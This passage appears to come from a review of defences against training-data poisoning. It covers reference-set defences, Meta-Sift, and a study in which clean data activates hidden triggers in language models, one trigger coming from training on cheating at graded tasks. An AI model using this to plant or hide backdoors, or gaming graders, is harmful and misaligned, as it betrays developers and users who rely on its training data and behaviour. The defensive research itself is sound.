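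How easily a developer can get a good root dataset depends on the project. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider had already trained the first version of its image model on clean data, so it could keep back 1,000 images. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, whose employees created a root dataset for next-word prediction by typing on its Gboard keyboard. An electricity company could use meters in its employees' homes, but those homes might not represent its customers. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) considers it unrealistic to expect a server to have representative data, and proposes using synthetic data derived from earlier versions of the shared model instead.

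Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset. They suggest that the provider's employees create and label the dataset, which excludes outsiders but still requires trusting the employees.

### When the reference set contains poison

Zeng and colleagues showed that a few bad examples in a reference set can ruin a defence, and their backdoor-removal results suggest why. Two methods they tested add suspected triggers to some of the reference images, keep the correct labels, and train the model on these images so that it forgets the backdoor. A poisoned image in the reference set instead reinforces the backdoor.

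With a clean reference set of 1,000 traffic-sign images, one method, Neural Cleanse, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 97.4% to 18.8%, and the other, I-BAU, reduced it to 12.6%. With 30 poisoned images in the set, the rate after Neural Cleanse was 62.7%. With just eight, the rate after I-BAU was 81.8%. Zeng and colleagues attribute I-BAU's greater sensitivity to the fact that it adds triggers to fewer reference images, so poisoned ones more easily outweigh them.

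Using software to choose the cleanest examples is not a reliable remedy. Each of five existing ways of finding outliers sometimes did worse than choosing at random. In one test, 10% of the dog pictures were poisoned, but all 100 pictures that one method selected as clean were poisoned. That method picks the images closest to a model's representation of a typical member of the class. The model was trained on the whole dataset, so the poison had probably changed that representation.

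Their own method, Meta-Sift, searches for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other:

choose B to maximise Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over every example z outside B

Here θ(B) is a model trained on the examples in B, and L measures its error on an example. If B contains the clean data, the model learns the real patterns and makes large errors on poisoned examples, which don't fit those patterns. Testing every split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights. It repeats this five times, scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, and keeps the images with the highest average weights.

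On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under each of 12 attacks. It took about eight minutes, while three of the five older methods needed at least an hour and a half. I-BAU worked slightly better with a set chosen by Meta-Sift than with randomly chosen clean images. When the researchers altered poisoned images to evade Meta-Sift, the images' weights rose, but none of the images reached the top 1,000.

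Meta-Sift reliably finds a clean subset of only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a reference set but too little to train a good model. It also assumes that most examples in each class are clean. That assumption is less safe for a rare class, such as an unusual road sign, because an attacker could more easily supply most of its examples. The same problem may arise for languages with little text online. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a defence for Hindi language models, looks for poison in the training data itself because large, reliable clean datasets may not exist for such languages.

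### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can activate a backdoor that the poisoned data couldn't create alone. This contradicts the assumption behind all the methods above that clean data is harmless at worst.

In their main experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained an unmodified copy of the model on 5,000 of the replies, which contained only numbers, and the copy never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added up to 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With the full amount, the newly trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise, even though a person checking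 the training data would have found no German in it.

Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in several other experiments:

| What the trigger caused | Poison only | Poison mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in the style of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Harmful or otherwise misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
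| Handwritten 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s read as 7s | 9.8% | 60.5% |

For the 19th-century style, the poisoned examples were outdated bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean ones were names from the same book that people still use. The misaligned answers came from a model trained on examples of cheating at small tasks, with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. That instruction became the trigger. The increase is smaller than in the other experiments, but the untrained model's rate was 4.3%, so the poisoned examples had almost no effect on their own. In the digits experiment, the trigger was a white patch in a corner of the image.

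The researchers suggest that clean data helps the model work out what the poison has in common. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell which one goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and ordinary questions don't involve number lists. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this as a formula for how strongly the trigger works:

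L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to make the model link a new behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind.

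The formula doesn't explain some results, such as a smaller model, Gemma, learning to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. But it correctly implies that clean data has the greatest effect when it resembles the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the model stopped answering in German. A developer would normally collect clean examples of the same task, which is the kind that strengthens the poison most.

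This makes it harder to test sources separately. A developer who trained a model on the poisoned lists alone would conclude that they were harmless. The provenance defence avoids that mistake because it tests each source alongside the others, but to detect the backdoor it would still have to check the model's answers to questions that mention Michael. Even then, it might flag the wrong source, because removing the clean lists would also remove the backdoor.

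The experiments used two fairly small language models and an image classifier, with poison that the researchers made themselves. They didn't test pretraining or the full training of larger models. Clean data also reduces the effect of poison in some cases. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the examples of people's preferred answers failed to create a general-purpose backdoor.

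Training on clean data after poisoned data, instead of mixing the two, has also had varied results. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to a particular person's voice. Further training on clean speech reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.3% or less in the speech-recognition model Whisper, but only from an average of 46.5% to 32.5% in a multimodal system.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything in the examples that identifies their source before mixing them, though they haven't tested this. In the German experiment, removing the names from all the examples did prevent the backdoor. Provenance records could create the same risk if the model reads them. If every example from a compromised sensor includes that sensor's serial number, the model could learn to use the number as a trigger. A developer can avoid this by storing the serial number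 in a separate file, where the provenance defence can still use it to group the data.
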